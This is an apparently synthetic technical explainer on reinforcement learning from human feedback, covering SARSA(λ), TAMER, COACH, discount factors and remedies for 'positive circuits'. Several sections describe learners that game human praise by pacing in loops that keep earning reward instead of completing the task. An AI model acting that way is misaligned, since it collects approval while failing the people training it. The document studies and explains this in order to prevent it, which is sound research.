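# Stability of value estimates under sparse, delayed and inconsistent human feedback

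## How a learner turns human reward into value estimates

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program receives a number, called the reward, after each action and learns to favour the actions that bring higher rewards. Usually a programmer writes a fixed rule that produces the reward. For example, a chess program might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every earlier move. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes such rules and demonstrations of the task as the most common ways of telling a learner what to do.

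A person, called the teacher, can also watch the learner and signal approval or disapproval while it learns. The number that represents this signal is called human reward. The teacher does not need to program anything or even be able to do the task. But people signal rarely and late, contradict themselves, and raise their standards as the learner improves.

Many learners turn these signals into value estimates, which are running predictions of how much reward will follow from an action. The estimates guide the learner's behaviour, and the behaviour the teacher sees influences the next signal. An early error can therefore grow as this loop repeats.

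### A robot in a corridor

In a simple example, a robot moves along a corridor of four cells, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right, with a door in cell 4. The teacher wants the robot to reach the door, and the session ends when it does. The robot's state, s, is the cell it occupies. In each state, its action, a, is to move left or right. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, usually a set of probabilities, such as "in cell 2, go right nine times in ten". After each move the teacher may press "good", which the robot records as a reward r of +1, or "bad", which it records as −1. If the teacher does nothing, a simple program records 0.

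The robot's aim is to collect a large return, the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. If "good" is worth 1 and γ = 0.9, a single "good" on the third move adds 0.9² = 0.81 to the return from the start. With γ = 0 it adds nothing, because only the reward for the first move counts.

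Q(s,a) is the robot's estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and then following its usual policy. If the estimates were right, the robot could choose well by comparing the two estimates in each cell. It begins with no information, so every estimate here starts at zero.

### The SARSA(λ) update

SARSA dates from work by Rummery and Niranjan in 1994. The name lists what each update uses: a state, an action, a reward, the next state and the next action. The robot takes action a in state s, records r, finds itself in s′ and chooses its next action a′. It then computes the temporal-difference (TD) error:

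δ = r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

The last term is the old estimate. The first two terms, the reward just received and the discounted estimate for what comes next, add up to a new estimate. A positive δ means the move went better than the old estimate implied.

SARSA(λ) corrects earlier moves as well as the latest one. For each pair of state and action it keeps an eligibility trace, E(s,a), a number that jumps when the robot takes that action and fades afterwards. DTU's *Week 12*, a teaching page from the Technical University of Denmark, sets out the order of operations. After computing δ, the program adds 1 to the trace of the move just made:

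E(s,a) ← E(s,a) + 1

It then changes every estimate in proportion to its trace, and lets all the traces fade:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + αδE(s,a)

E(s,a) ← γλE(s,a)

The step size α sets how much one experience changes an estimate. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far back the correction reaches. At λ = 0, only the estimate for the latest move changes. The correction also shrinks by a factor of γ for each step back, because a reward that comes k steps after a move counts only γᵏ toward that move's return.

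In this example, α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.8, so traces are multiplied by 0.72 at each step. The robot starts in cell 1 and moves right, and the teacher does nothing. The reward and the value estimates in the formula are all zero, so δ = 0 and no estimate changes, but the trace for "right in cell 1" is now 0.72.

The robot moves right again, from cell 2 to cell 3, and the teacher presses "good". Both estimates in cell 3 are zero, so the robot chooses its next action at random, and it chooses left. The error is δ = 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1. The estimate for "right in cell 2" rises by 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5. The estimate for the previous move also rises, by 0.5 × 1 × 0.72 = 0.36, although the teacher gave no feedback on that move.

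The robot takes the action it picked at random and steps back to cell 2, away from the door. The teacher gives no feedback, so the reward is 0. The robot chooses to move right next, and the error is δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45.

| Move | Teacher | δ | Q(1, right) | Q(2, right) | Q(3, left) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right from cell 1 | nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| right from cell 2 | "good" | 1 | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0 |
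| left from cell 3 | nothing | 0.45 | 0.477 | 0.662 | 0.225 |

All three estimates went up on the third move, although nobody pressed anything. The step away from the door now has a positive value because it leads back to a cell where the robot once earned praise. This is called bootstrapping, which means the program corrects one estimate using another, without waiting to see the full return. Bootstrapping lets a learner improve during a session and carry the effect of one press back along a chain of moves. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that traces can also speed up learning when rewards are sparse, as a human teacher's usually are. However, the effect of a misplaced press spreads in the same way, and later estimates build on it.

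### Three uses for the same button press

The robot above uses human reward in place of a programmed reward. Q-learning, a close relative of SARSA, can do the same, but its TD error uses the highest estimate in the next state instead of the estimate for the action the robot will actually take. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes an early example, a Q-learning agent that Thomaz and Breazeal built for a virtual kitchen. The agent added the teacher's reward to the task's reward and tried to maximise the discounted total. A learner that uses human reward this way tries to accumulate approval, so it can value an action highly just because the action leads to a state where approval is easy to get.

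Knox and Stone built TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) on a different interpretation of the signal. They argued that an attentive teacher has already considered where a move will lead, so a press is a judgment of the last move or two and the learner doesn't need to add up discounted future rewards. TAMER uses the presses as labels to train a model that predicts human reward for each state and action. It corrects the model by the difference between the actual and predicted reward, and takes the action with the highest prediction. In the corridor, if a table stores a separate entry for each state and action, the "good" in cell 2 would raise the prediction for going right there but not the prediction for a step back from cell 3 that received no feedback.

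COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), described in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), does not keep a table of values. The teacher's feedback changes the policy directly, with "good" making the recent action more probable and "bad" making it less so. COACH treats this feedback as an estimate of the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the learner's usual behaviour in that state. Other actor-critic learners compute the advantage from value estimates, but in COACH the teacher supplies it after watching the learner long enough to form a view of what it normally does.

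The choice changes the effect of weak praise. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, to stay still near a ball, rewarding it with many rapid presses that summed to a large number. They also taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder alone. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still and they rewarded it with a single press. It then drove forward, because one press was less than the model had predicted and the correction lowered the estimate for staying below the estimate for driving forward. Under COACH, any praise strengthens the action. A SARSA learner with γ = 0 would behave as TAMER did, because its δ is then the press minus the old estimate.

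### Where a human teacher departs from the proofs

Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) proved in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that SARSA with λ = 0 converges with probability one to the true values of the best possible policy, under certain conditions. The learner must keep its estimates in a lookup table with one entry per state and action, and must try every action in every state infinitely often. Its step sizes must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. Its exploration, meaning its deliberate choice of actions that don't look best, must fall to zero over time. For example, after n visits to a state, the learner can choose a random action there with probability c/n, where c is between 0 and 1.

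The standard model also defines rewards as depending only on the current state and action, as Cichosz explained in the 1990s in *Truncating Temporal Differences*.

The theorem does not cover λ > 0, nor robots with too many states for a table, which compute their estimates from weighted features of the state instead. *On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) reviews the proofs for that case, which concern particular variants. One variant holds the policy fixed while the learner evaluates it, and its proof requires the policy to be only weakly sensitive to changes in the estimates. According to *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Zhang formally verified convergence for a general class of such updates in 2025, using the proof-checking language Lean. The mathematics is well established,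 but three of its premises fail when the teacher is human.

The theorem assumes a fixed reward function, and human feedback can break that assumption. MacGlashan and colleagues had people train a virtual dog and rate its moves on a scale from −50 to 50. For the same step, people who had watched the dog behave badly gave an average rating of 9.8, while people who had watched it do moderately well gave −18.3. No function of state and action alone can return both numbers. Random mistakes are less of a problem. A teacher who hits the wrong button one time in five, at random, turns a reward of +1 into an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. That average is fixed and the reward's variance is finite, so the theorem still applies. It stops applying when the inconsistency depends on something that the state leaves out, such as the learner's past or the teacher's mood.

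The proofs also assume a reward on every step. In chess, a zero is a real reward because the rules assign nothing to an ordinary move, but a zero from a teacher may mean that the teacher is indifferent, satisfied or away, and the program's designer has to decide how to interpret it. Random silence would also be fairly harmless. If the teacher rewarded a random third of the moves that deserved it and punished a random third of the bad ones, every average would shrink by the same factor and the best policy would stay the same. But observed teachers don't withhold feedback at random, and MacGlashan and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which people gave less of it as training went on.

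Late feedback can also be credited to the wrong action. Human feedback typically trails the event by 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, and the TurtleBot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so a press could come about 6 to 24 actions late. Traces help a little. With the corridor's fading factor of 0.72, an action six steps before the press gets 14 per cent of the correction and one 24 steps before gets less than 0.05 per cent, while the action that coincides with the press gets all of it. Cichosz mentions a suggestion in the literature that λ > 0 works better when rewards depend on the past. If so, the 2000 theorem does not cover the version of SARSA best suited to late feedback.

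The proof requires exploration to fade and step sizes to shrink. Singh and colleagues point out that a learner with fading exploration adapts more and more slowly, and shrinking step sizes have the same effect. If a teacher's standards change, the learner must still be able to change late in training, so a designer who follows the theorem exactly gives up some of the learner's ability to follow the teacher.

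### Three meanings of "stable"

Papers and designers use the word "stable" for at least three properties. The first is that the estimates settle, so further experience changes them little. The second is that the behaviour continues after the teacher stops giving feedback, so the robot still goes to the door next week when nobody is pressing buttons. The third is that the settled behaviour is what the teacher wanted. Convergence theorems are about the estimates, and they bear on the third property only if the reward correctly expresses what the teacher wants.

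Value estimates can settle without the trained behaviour lasting. For example, a robot with γ = 0 and α = 0.5 records silence as a reward of 0. In cell 2, its estimate for right is 1 and its estimate for left is 0.2, left over from a stray press. The teacher is satisfied with the training and stops giving feedback. Each unrewarded move to the right then halves the estimate for right, to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. After three visits, left has the higher estimate and the robot turns round. This is unlearning, the loss of behaviour that the teacher still wants. If the silence continues, all the estimates that the robot keeps revisiting sink toward zero, where they are stable but no longer show which direction is better.

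Behaviour can also stay stable while the value estimates change. Knox and Stone observe that a TAMER learner needs only to rank the actions in each state as the teacher would. The robot will act the same as long as that ranking stays correct, even if the estimates are very inaccurate.

Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, call a programmed reward flawless by definition, because together with the workings of the environment it determines which behaviour is best. In theory, then, nobody needs to ask whether the behaviour the learner settles on is wanted. They call human reward rich in information but flawed. In the corridor, human reward can cause trouble even when the teacher makes no mistakes. Suppose the teacher presses "good" immediately after every step to the right and does nothing when the robot steps left.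 The reward function is fixed, every zero is deliberate, and every press rewards the correct move. Suppose also that the learner meets all the conditions of the 2000 theorem, with γ = 0.9.

In cell 3 the robot can go right, collect one "good" at the door and end the session, which is worth exactly 1. Or it can step left and come back, over and over. The values of that loop must satisfy two equations:

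Q(2, right) = 1 + 0.9 × Q(3, left)

Q(3, left) = 0 + 0.9 × Q(2, right)

The solution is Q(2, right) = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26 and Q(3, left) ≈ 4.74. Since 4.74 is more than 1, the trained robot turns back just short of the door and paces between cells 2 and 3 until the session ends. MacGlashan and colleagues report that such loops, called positive circuits, often arose in earlier research with real teachers that treated human feedback as a reward to maximise.

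The robot's estimates are correct, since pacing earns more discounted praise than arriving. The TD error is zero on both moves of the loop, so a designer who watched only this error would conclude that training had succeeded.

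## Choosing how far ahead the learner looks, and whether tasks end

The corridor robot paced in front of the door because the designer chose a high discount factor, γ = 0.9, and ended the session on arrival, which cut off all further praise. A designer can change either choice, and what the teacher must do depends on which one is changed.

### The value of a loop

Suppose a learner can repeat a loop of behaviour for ever, and the teacher's feedback comes to r on every step of it. Let V be the value of being in the loop. Each step earns r and leaves the learner with the same V ahead of it, discounted once:

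V = r + γV, which gives V = r/(1 − γ)

Suppose the goal is now one step away. Reaching it earns a reward G and ends the episode, which is one attempt at the task. The learner collects nothing after that, so going to the goal is worth exactly G. A learner with accurate estimates goes there only if G is greater than r/(1 − γ).

| γ | A loop that pays 0.5 per step | Turning back at the corridor door, where arriving pays 1 |
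|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1.67 | 1.37 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 4.74 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 49.7 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |

The corridor loop also averages 0.5 per step, but its values are a little lower because the robot has to take the unrewarded step first. Turning back is worth γ/(1 − γ²), which exceeds the value of 1 for going through the door when γ is above about 0.618. Below that, the robot goes through the door given the same button presses. At γ = 0.9, the teacher could get it through the door by pressing "good" five times for arriving, but at 0.99 it would take fifty presses, and at γ = 1 no number would be enough.

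A more distant goal can need a larger reward to compete with the loop. If the teacher gives r for each step toward the goal, as for each step of the loop, the threshold for the goal's reward stays at r/(1 − γ) at any distance. If the steps before the goal are unrewarded, each one shrinks the value of the goal's reward by another factor of γ, which raises the threshold. With r = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the reward must exceed 5 for a goal one step away and 14.3 for a goal behind ten unrewarded steps.

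Researchers had met such loops in the 1990s with programmed rewards. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, linked them to human teachers and called this the positive circuits problem. They also noticed that earlier projects with human teachers had nearly all used low discount factors, from 0 to 0.9, although γ is rarely below 0.9 when the reward is programmed. Nobody had pointed out this pattern before, and Knox and Stone had to write to some of the researchers to find out what values they had used. The one apparent exception was a controller for a prosthetic arm with γ = 0.99, but the effect of a discount factor also depends on the length of a step. The controller took a step every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second ahead was 200 steps away and was weighted by only 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13.

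### People praise more than they punish

A positive circuit requires a loop along which the teacher's praise outweighs the punishment, which is likely when the teacher is generous overall. If the teacher adds a small bonus c to every signal, the return with k steps left in the episode rises by c(1 + γ + … + γᵏ⁻¹), which grows with k. The bonus carries no information about which action is right, but it rewards the learner for prolonging the episode.

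Most teachers seem to be generous. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal described how 18 people taught Sophie, the Q-learning agent in the virtual kitchen, to bake a cake, using a mouse to send any value between −1 and +1. On average, 69.8 per cent of a person's signals were positive. Most of the teachers already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still getting most things wrong, which counted against the researchers' first suspicion that she had earned more praise as she improved. Some participants said in interviews that they thought she would learn better from positive feedback. The researchers also suggested that people gave up on punishment because Sophie did not visibly react to it.

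Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, reexamined the logs of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents, 27 on the video game Tetris and 19 on a driving task. Forty-five of them gave more praise than punishment in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris teachers gave more praise than punishment even though their agents could not clear ten lines in a game.

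These figures come from learners that looked only a short way ahead, so generous feedback did little damage. Sophie's discount factor (γ) was 0.75, so a loop that gives a reward of 0.5 per step has a value of only 2, and all but one of the 18 people taught Sophie the task. TAMER uses γ = 0. A separate experiment is needed to find out what happens when the learner looks further ahead, and whether people then stay as generous.

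### Raising the discount factor in tasks that end

Knox and Stone first tested different discount factors without live teachers, using mountain car, a standard problem in which a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it can reach the top of one. They fitted a model of human reward to the logs of each of the 19 people who had trained TAMER on this task, then froze the models. Each model supplied the reward for a SARSA(λ) learner, with λ = 0.84 and a step size of 0.01, that also searched up to three steps ahead before choosing a move. The learner trained for 4,000 episodes at each of 15 discount factors between 0 and 1. An episode stopped after 400 steps if the car had not reached the top.

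Over the last 500 episodes, all 19 models gave the worst possible performance at γ = 1, and 18 did so at γ = 0.99. But with every model, the car collected more predicted human reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, so the poor performance was not due to a failure to maximise reward. Knox and Stone watched five of the γ = 1 cars, and each circled through roughly the same states until time ran out.

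The γ = 1 learners did well early in training. How long this lasted varied by model, but performance then collapsed quickly to the worst score. A designer who had tested one of them during the good period would have approved it. Its task performance then fell as it learned from further experience which behavior earned the most reward.

The evidence from frozen models is limited because the 19 people had been teaching a γ = 0 learner, and they might have praised differently if they had seen the car going round in circles. Knox and Stone therefore ran a live experiment in which each teacher trained a robot that used the discount factor under test.

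For this they built VI-TAMER, which adds planning to TAMER's model of human reward, R̂(s,a). Value iteration, a planning method that needs a map of the environment, works out what the model implies for every state:

V(s) ← max over a of [R̂(s,a) + γV(s′)]

Here s′ is the state that action a leads to. The task was a grid of 30 cells in which the shortest route from start to goal took 19 moves. The robot moved about every 0.8 seconds, and in that time the program swept through all 30 cells about 40 times. The robot's actions were therefore almost optimal under its current reward model. If it performed badly, Knox and Stone could attribute the failure to the objective rather than to slow learning.

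They recruited people online to teach the robot to find water as fast as possible, using one key for reward and one for punishment. They assigned each person to a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. After they removed unusable records, the groups had 10, 8, 10, 7 and 7 people. Training ended when the robot had reached the goal five times or taken 300 steps.

Success fell as γ rose. Clearly more robots reached the goal all five times with γ = 0 than with γ = 1 (p = 0.0006). The difference was smaller between γ = 0 and γ = 0.9 (p = 0.03) and not significant between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 (p = 0.44), though with ten people in one group and eight in the other, only a large difference could have reached significance.

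At each discount factor, the robots that reached the goal were those whose ratio of praise to punishment was below a cutoff. The cutoff fell as γ rose and the robot looked further ahead, as the r/(1 − γ) threshold implies. Most teachers in the two groups with the highest γ punished more than they praised, while everyone in the γ = 0 group praised more. One person in the γ = 0.9 group wrote that the reward key got little response and only the punishment key worked. So people may adapt to a far-sighted learner. They may instead have kept to the same rules throughout, since any sensible rule leads to more punishment when the robot misbehaves more.

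Knox and Stone also searched the final reward models for loops with a positive total. They found at least one in 35 of the 42 models, including half of those from teachers who had mostly punished. All ten teachers in the γ = 0 group had created such a loop, but it did no harm because a robot with γ = 0 never adds up the rewards along it. With γ = 1, any positive loop is enough to trap a robot, so 35 of the teachers would have trapped one. At lower discount factors, the loop also has to be worth more than the goal, so fewer would have.

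### Sending the learner back to the start

The other setting is whether the task ends at the goal. In an episodic task it does, and the value after the goal is zero. The designer can instead make the task continuing, so that the learner treats the goal as a passage back to the start and praise for the next attempt counts toward the value of finishing this one. In SARSA this changes only the update for the last move of an attempt. The error for that move is normally δ = r − Q(s,a), and in the continuing version it is δ = r + γQ(s₀,a₀) − Q(s,a), where s₀ and a₀ are the first state and action of the next attempt.

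In the corridor, this is enough to get the robot through the door. If the door leads back to cell 1, a robot that always moves right earns a "good" on every step, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Turning back in cell 3 means one step without praise and is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Going right has the higher value at any γ between 0 and 1, because it is worth 1/(1 − γ) and turning back is worth γ times that. General generosity also stops mattering, because a bonus c on every step of a task that never ends adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every action and leaves their ranking unchanged.

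Knox and Stone repeated the grid-world experiment in this form with 107 people. Success no longer fell as γ rose from 0 to 0.99, and the group with γ = 0.99 had the highest share of robots that reached the goal all five times. Performance was lower at γ = 1, where a task that never ends has infinite value whatever the learner does. The link between praise and failure also disappeared. In the groups with γ of 0.9 or less, the more successful robots had received relatively more praise, as expected of a working reward signal.

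If every γ below 1 trains equally well, a designer needs some other reason to choose a high one. Knox and Stone looked for one by testing what the robots had learned besides the route. They placed each robot that had reached the goal five times within 300 steps in ten cells off the shortest path, some of which it might never have visited. With γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 robots reached the goal from all ten cells, and robots with lower discount factors did so less often. Knox and Stone then blocked the usual route two cells before the goal. Nine of the 19 robots with γ = 0.99 found another way round, compared with one of 14 at γ = 0.9, one of 12 at γ = 1, and none at γ = 0 or 0.7.

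A robot with γ = 0 has learned only which move the teacher liked in each cell, so when the block removes that move, it has learned nothing about where to go instead. A robot with a high γ has learned that the region around the goal is valuable and can plan a new route there. Still, nine out of 19 is fewer than half. Robots with different discount factors may also have visited different cells during training, which could account for some of the difference, as Knox and Stone point out for the off-path test.

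Unlike most learners, VI-TAMER knew the map and updated every cell all the time. SARSA(λ) updates only the states it visits, and this bias toward familiar states causes additional problems when praise is common. Knox and Stone reran mountain car as a continuing task with the same SARSA(λ) learner and the same 19 reward models. The car reached the top sooner than in the episodic version at every γ from 0.3 upward, by 4.7 steps per episode at 0.3 and by 153.3 at 0.99. It did best at γ = 0.7, but its lead over γ = 0 there was only 8.4 steps and not statistically significant. It did especially badly above 0.9. For this kind of learner, making the task continuing reduced the harm from a high discount factor but did not make a high discount factor a good choice.

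### Praise as information and praise as payment

The learner got into loops in these experiments because it treated each feedback signal as something to collect. Whether this is the learner's mistake or the teacher's depends on what people mean when they give praise.

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) describe two ways a teacher may use praise. It may be an incentive, which the teacher expects the learner to get as much of as possible, or it may be a message that the last action was correct. When the task is a single choice, such as which lever to press, both uses lead to the same feedback. In a task with several steps, the feedback differs, because a teacher using incentives has to make sure the learner can't gain net reward by repeating a loop of actions, while a teacher who is only marking actions as right or wrong has no reason to check.

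They tested this with a virtual dog on a grid of nine tiles. The correct route was a path from the bottom left corner to a house at the top right (up, up, right, right), and the other four tiles were a garden that the dog had to stay out of. Thirty-nine people saw every possible move once, each made by a different dog, and responded on a scale from a mild shock (−1) through doing nothing (0) to a few treats (+1). The experimenters then added up each person's responses along a loop that begins on the path and returns through the garden: up, up, right, down, down, left. The average total was +1.20, and the total was positive for 36 of the 39 people.

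That is 0.2 per step, so the loop is worth about 20 at γ = 0.99. Walking to the house is worth at most 4, even if the teacher gives the maximum reward for all four correct moves.

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues examined the same responses more strictly. When asked, 35 of the 39 teachers had said that a dog would rather take two scoldings to get four rounds of praise than get nothing at all. Ho and colleagues then checked five loops, counting a loop only if the teacher's own answers implied that the dog would come out ahead. The result was again 36 of 39, by coincidence. They also computed the best behaviour for a learner with γ = 0.99 directly from each teacher's feedback, and for 38 of the 39 that behaviour was to go round in a loop.

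These teachers' average response over all the moves was −0.03, which is not statistically different from zero. A surplus of praise makes positive circuits more likely, but a teacher who punishes as much as they reward can still leave one, because rewards need to outweigh punishments only along one particular route.

The responses fell into two large groups. Fifteen people rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 judged the tile the dog stepped onto, and rewarded any step along the path, even one away from the house. Ho and colleagues call this state training. It creates a simple loop, since the dog can walk back and forth on the path and collect praise in both directions. Only five of the 16 left out the house when asked to describe the task, so most of them knew where the dog was supposed to go.

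People become less generous as a learner improves. In the 2015 paper, 37 people taught a single dog over eight simulated days. The experimenters programmed the dog to improve regardless of the feedback, and on the last day it walked the six-step loop. The loop's average total had dropped to +0.67, and 24 of the 37 people gave it a positive total. The 2019 paper added a longer version in which the dog performed perfectly for seven days before it walked the loop. The average was then +0.19, too close to zero to distinguish from it. Teachers still rewarded the correct steps, though less than before. A loop's total can therefore shrink by itself when the learner is already good. But a learner that finds the loop early never becomes good, so its teacher never starts giving less.

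The final set of experiments in the 2019 paper, three studies with 180 people each, tested this case with learners that responded to the feedback. Each person taught one learner for ten simulated days, and a day ended when the learner reached the house or had taken ten steps. Four kinds of learner tried to maximise reward. Two used Q-learning with eligibility traces, and two planned ahead with a map. In each pair, one started with neutral value estimates and the other with high ones. Two further kinds of learner treated feedback as evidence about what the teacher wanted.

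The evidence-based learner starts with a list of every policy the teacher might have in mind and a probability for each. After each signal it raises the probability of policies that fit the signal and lowers the rest, using Bayes' rule:

P(policy | feedback) ∝ P(policy) × P(feedback | policy)

Ho and colleagues set the likelihood of a signal f, between −1 and +1, at 1/(1 + e⁻²ᶠ) if the action was the one the teacher wanted and 1/(1 + e²ᶠ) if it was not. A full "good" (f = +1) has a likelihood of 0.88 in the first case and 0.12 in the second. If the corridor robot starts by assigning equal probability to the teacher wanting left or right in cell 2, one "good" for going right raises the probability of right from 50 to 88 per cent, and a second raises it to 98 per cent. Further praise makes the robot more certain about what to do in cell 2 but does not make returning there from another cell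 more valuable, so the robot cannot gain by moving in a loop.

People taught every kind of learner to stay on the path, but they could reliably teach only the evidence-based learners to go into the house. The reward-maximising learners stayed on the path in a loop that kept earning praise, and the better a learner was at maximising reward, the worse it tended to do the task. Of these, Q-learning with neutral starting estimates came closest to success, because it often settled for a smaller reward and didn't find the loop.

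It was possible to teach the task with incentives. Ho and colleagues also simulated a teacher who gave a large reward for entering the house from the path, punished steps backward or into the garden, and gave nothing for the correct steps in between. All the learners eventually learned the task from this teacher. The human teachers would have had to switch to a similar scheme once they saw their dog pacing, and they had ten days to do so.

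In the first study, rewards for correct steps before the last one began at around 0.6 and fell by about 0.01 a day, and they fell no faster for learners that were exploiting the rewards. Learners that planned with a map, the most effective exploiters, received slightly more reward. The second study removed the learner's random moves so that teachers could see more clearly what it had learned. Rewards fell by about 0.03 a day for all learners alike, and reward-maximising learners got slightly more praise for steps close to the house. In the third study, the learner was a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without walking on the carpet, and the pattern of feedback did not differ detectably between learners.

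This is good evidence that a designer should not count on teachers to remove a loop, even one they can see the learner using. It is weaker evidence about how often loops arise, because all these experiments used the same nine tiles, and Ho and colleagues chose the layout so that a reasonable habit of praising correct moves would produce a loop. Knox and Stone's 35 of 42 comes from a different map and a task with a longer route, so the layout alone is probably not responsible, but both settings were small grids with online participants.

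Later work on punishment is consistent with this. *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference* reports experiments in which people expected harmless punishments to work as well as harmful ones, as long as the message was clear.

### What each remedy asks of the teacher

**A low discount factor** is the simplest remedy. At γ = 0, a loop is worth no more than its next step. But the teacher then has to show the learner what to do in every situation, because feedback about the goal has no effect on the moves that lead there. Knox and Stone describe this as micromanagement. In the blocked-route test, no robot with γ below 0.9 found its way round. A value such as 0.7 is a compromise. It does not rule out loops, but it lowers the reward needed at the goal enough that a teacher may be able to provide it. A loop that yields 0.5 per step is then worth 1.67, which is less than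 two presses at the goal.

**Making the task continuing** adds almost no work for the teacher, who gives the same feedback as before. It can also help when the task has endings that the teacher doesn't want. Knox and Stone added a pit to the grid, closer to the start than the goal was, and ran VI-TAMER at γ = 0.99 in the episodic and continuing versions. Robots in the continuing version were far more likely to reach the goal ten times (p < 0.0001). But this remedy works only if the teacher rewards progress more than moving away from the goal. If a state-training teacher praises every step in the corridor in both directions, pacing and going through the door both earn 10, so the robot has no reason to choose the door. Setting γ to 0 would not help either, because both directions earn the same immediate reward.

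The learner also has to be good at finding the most valuable behaviour. In 2014, Knox and Stone recommended continuing tasks with a high discount factor (γ) for research, but a low one for practical systems, because practical learners would mainly update states near their current one. Their mountain-car results support this caution for SARSA(λ).

**Making all reward negative** removes positive circuits. If every step has negative reward, going around a loop always lowers the total, and the learner does best by finishing quickly. The designer could leave the buttons as they are and have the program subtract 2 from each signal, so that "good" becomes −1, silence −2 and "bad" −3. But a quick bad ending can then score higher than a slower good one. Suppose a stairwell is one step behind the robot's starting point and the door is ten steps ahead, with γ = 0.9. Ten steps to the door, with a "good"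 for each, total −6.5, while falling down the stairs, with a "bad", totals −3. The robot therefore goes down the stairs, even though the teacher praised every step toward the door and punished the fall.

Knox and Stone rejected this remedy for that reason. It works only if the designer knows in advance that every ending is a success, and it stops the teacher from deciding which endings are good. A teacher could restore the balance by punishing the fall more heavily, but would need to know how long the route to the door was and how the program had changed their signals.

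**Potential-based shaping** is a way of paying for progress without paying for loops. Ho and colleagues cite it from a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states closer to success. For a move from s to s′, the learner receives

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a loop of n steps that starts and ends in s, the potentials of the states in between cancel, and the discounted total is (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s). This is zero at γ = 1, and negative at lower discount factors if Φ(s) is positive. For example, if cell 2 of the corridor has a potential of 2, cell 3 has a potential of 3, and γ = 0.9, then moving right from cell 2 earns 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7, and moving back earns 0.9 × 2 − 3 = −1.2. The round trip totals 0.7 − 0.9 × 1.2 = −0.38, so the robot loses reward by pacing between the two cells.

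A teacher could try to give feedback in this form by hand, subtracting slightly more for each retreat than they gave for the advance, but the experiments with live learners suggest that people will not do this unprompted. Alternatively, the teacher could rate situations instead of actions, and the program could use the ratings as potentials and compute the shaping rewards from them. But these rewards cancel on every route, not only on loops. If γ is below 1 and all end states have a potential of 0, the shaping rewards from a given starting state add up to −Φ(s) whatever the learner does. They can speed up learning, but they can't change which behaviour is best, so some other reward has to define the task. If the teacher's approval is the robot's only reward, turning all of it into potentials leaves the robot with no reason to prefer the door over the far end of the corridor.

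## Setting starting values, traces and exploration so that early praise does not lock behaviour in

A learner can get caught in a positive circuit even when its value estimates are perfectly accurate. It can also get stuck because its estimates are wrong, even in a task with no positive circuit and with γ = 0.

Three ordinary conditions are enough for early praise to lock behaviour in: the estimates start at 0, the teacher mostly gives praise, and SARSA(λ) changes the estimates only for actions the learner has taken. The estimate for the first praised action rises above 0, while those for untried actions stay at 0. The learner repeats the praised action and earns more praise, which widens the gap. The teacher may know that another action is better but can't tell the learner, because the button only lets the teacher judge what the learner has already done.

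### Eighty visits to find the better route

Suppose a robot often passes a junction where it can take a long route or a short one. The teacher, who has a slider instead of buttons, gives 0.5 for the long route and 1 for the short one. The discount factor is 0, the step size α is 0.2 and the value estimates for both routes start at 0. The robot picks a route at random on one visit in ten and otherwise takes the route with the higher estimate.

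If the robot takes the long route first, its estimate for that route rises to 0.1 and it then prefers that route. It tries the short route only when the random choice selects it, on 5 per cent of visits. Each try moves the short route's estimate a fifth of the remaining distance to 1, so the estimate goes to 0.2, 0.36, 0.488 and 0.59. The long route's estimate has meanwhile settled near 0.5, so the short route needs four tries to overtake it. Four tries take about 80 visits on average, and roughly two robots in five would need more.

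Few teachers would wait that long. In Knox and Stone's longest grid-world training sessions, the robot took 450 steps among 30 cells, an average of 15 visits per cell.

Sparse feedback makes the wait longer. If the teacher responds to a random third of the moves and the program updates its estimates only after a response, the short route needs 12 tries on average, or 240 visits. Recording silence as 0 has a different drawback, because a first try that gets no response leaves the short route's estimate unchanged at 0.

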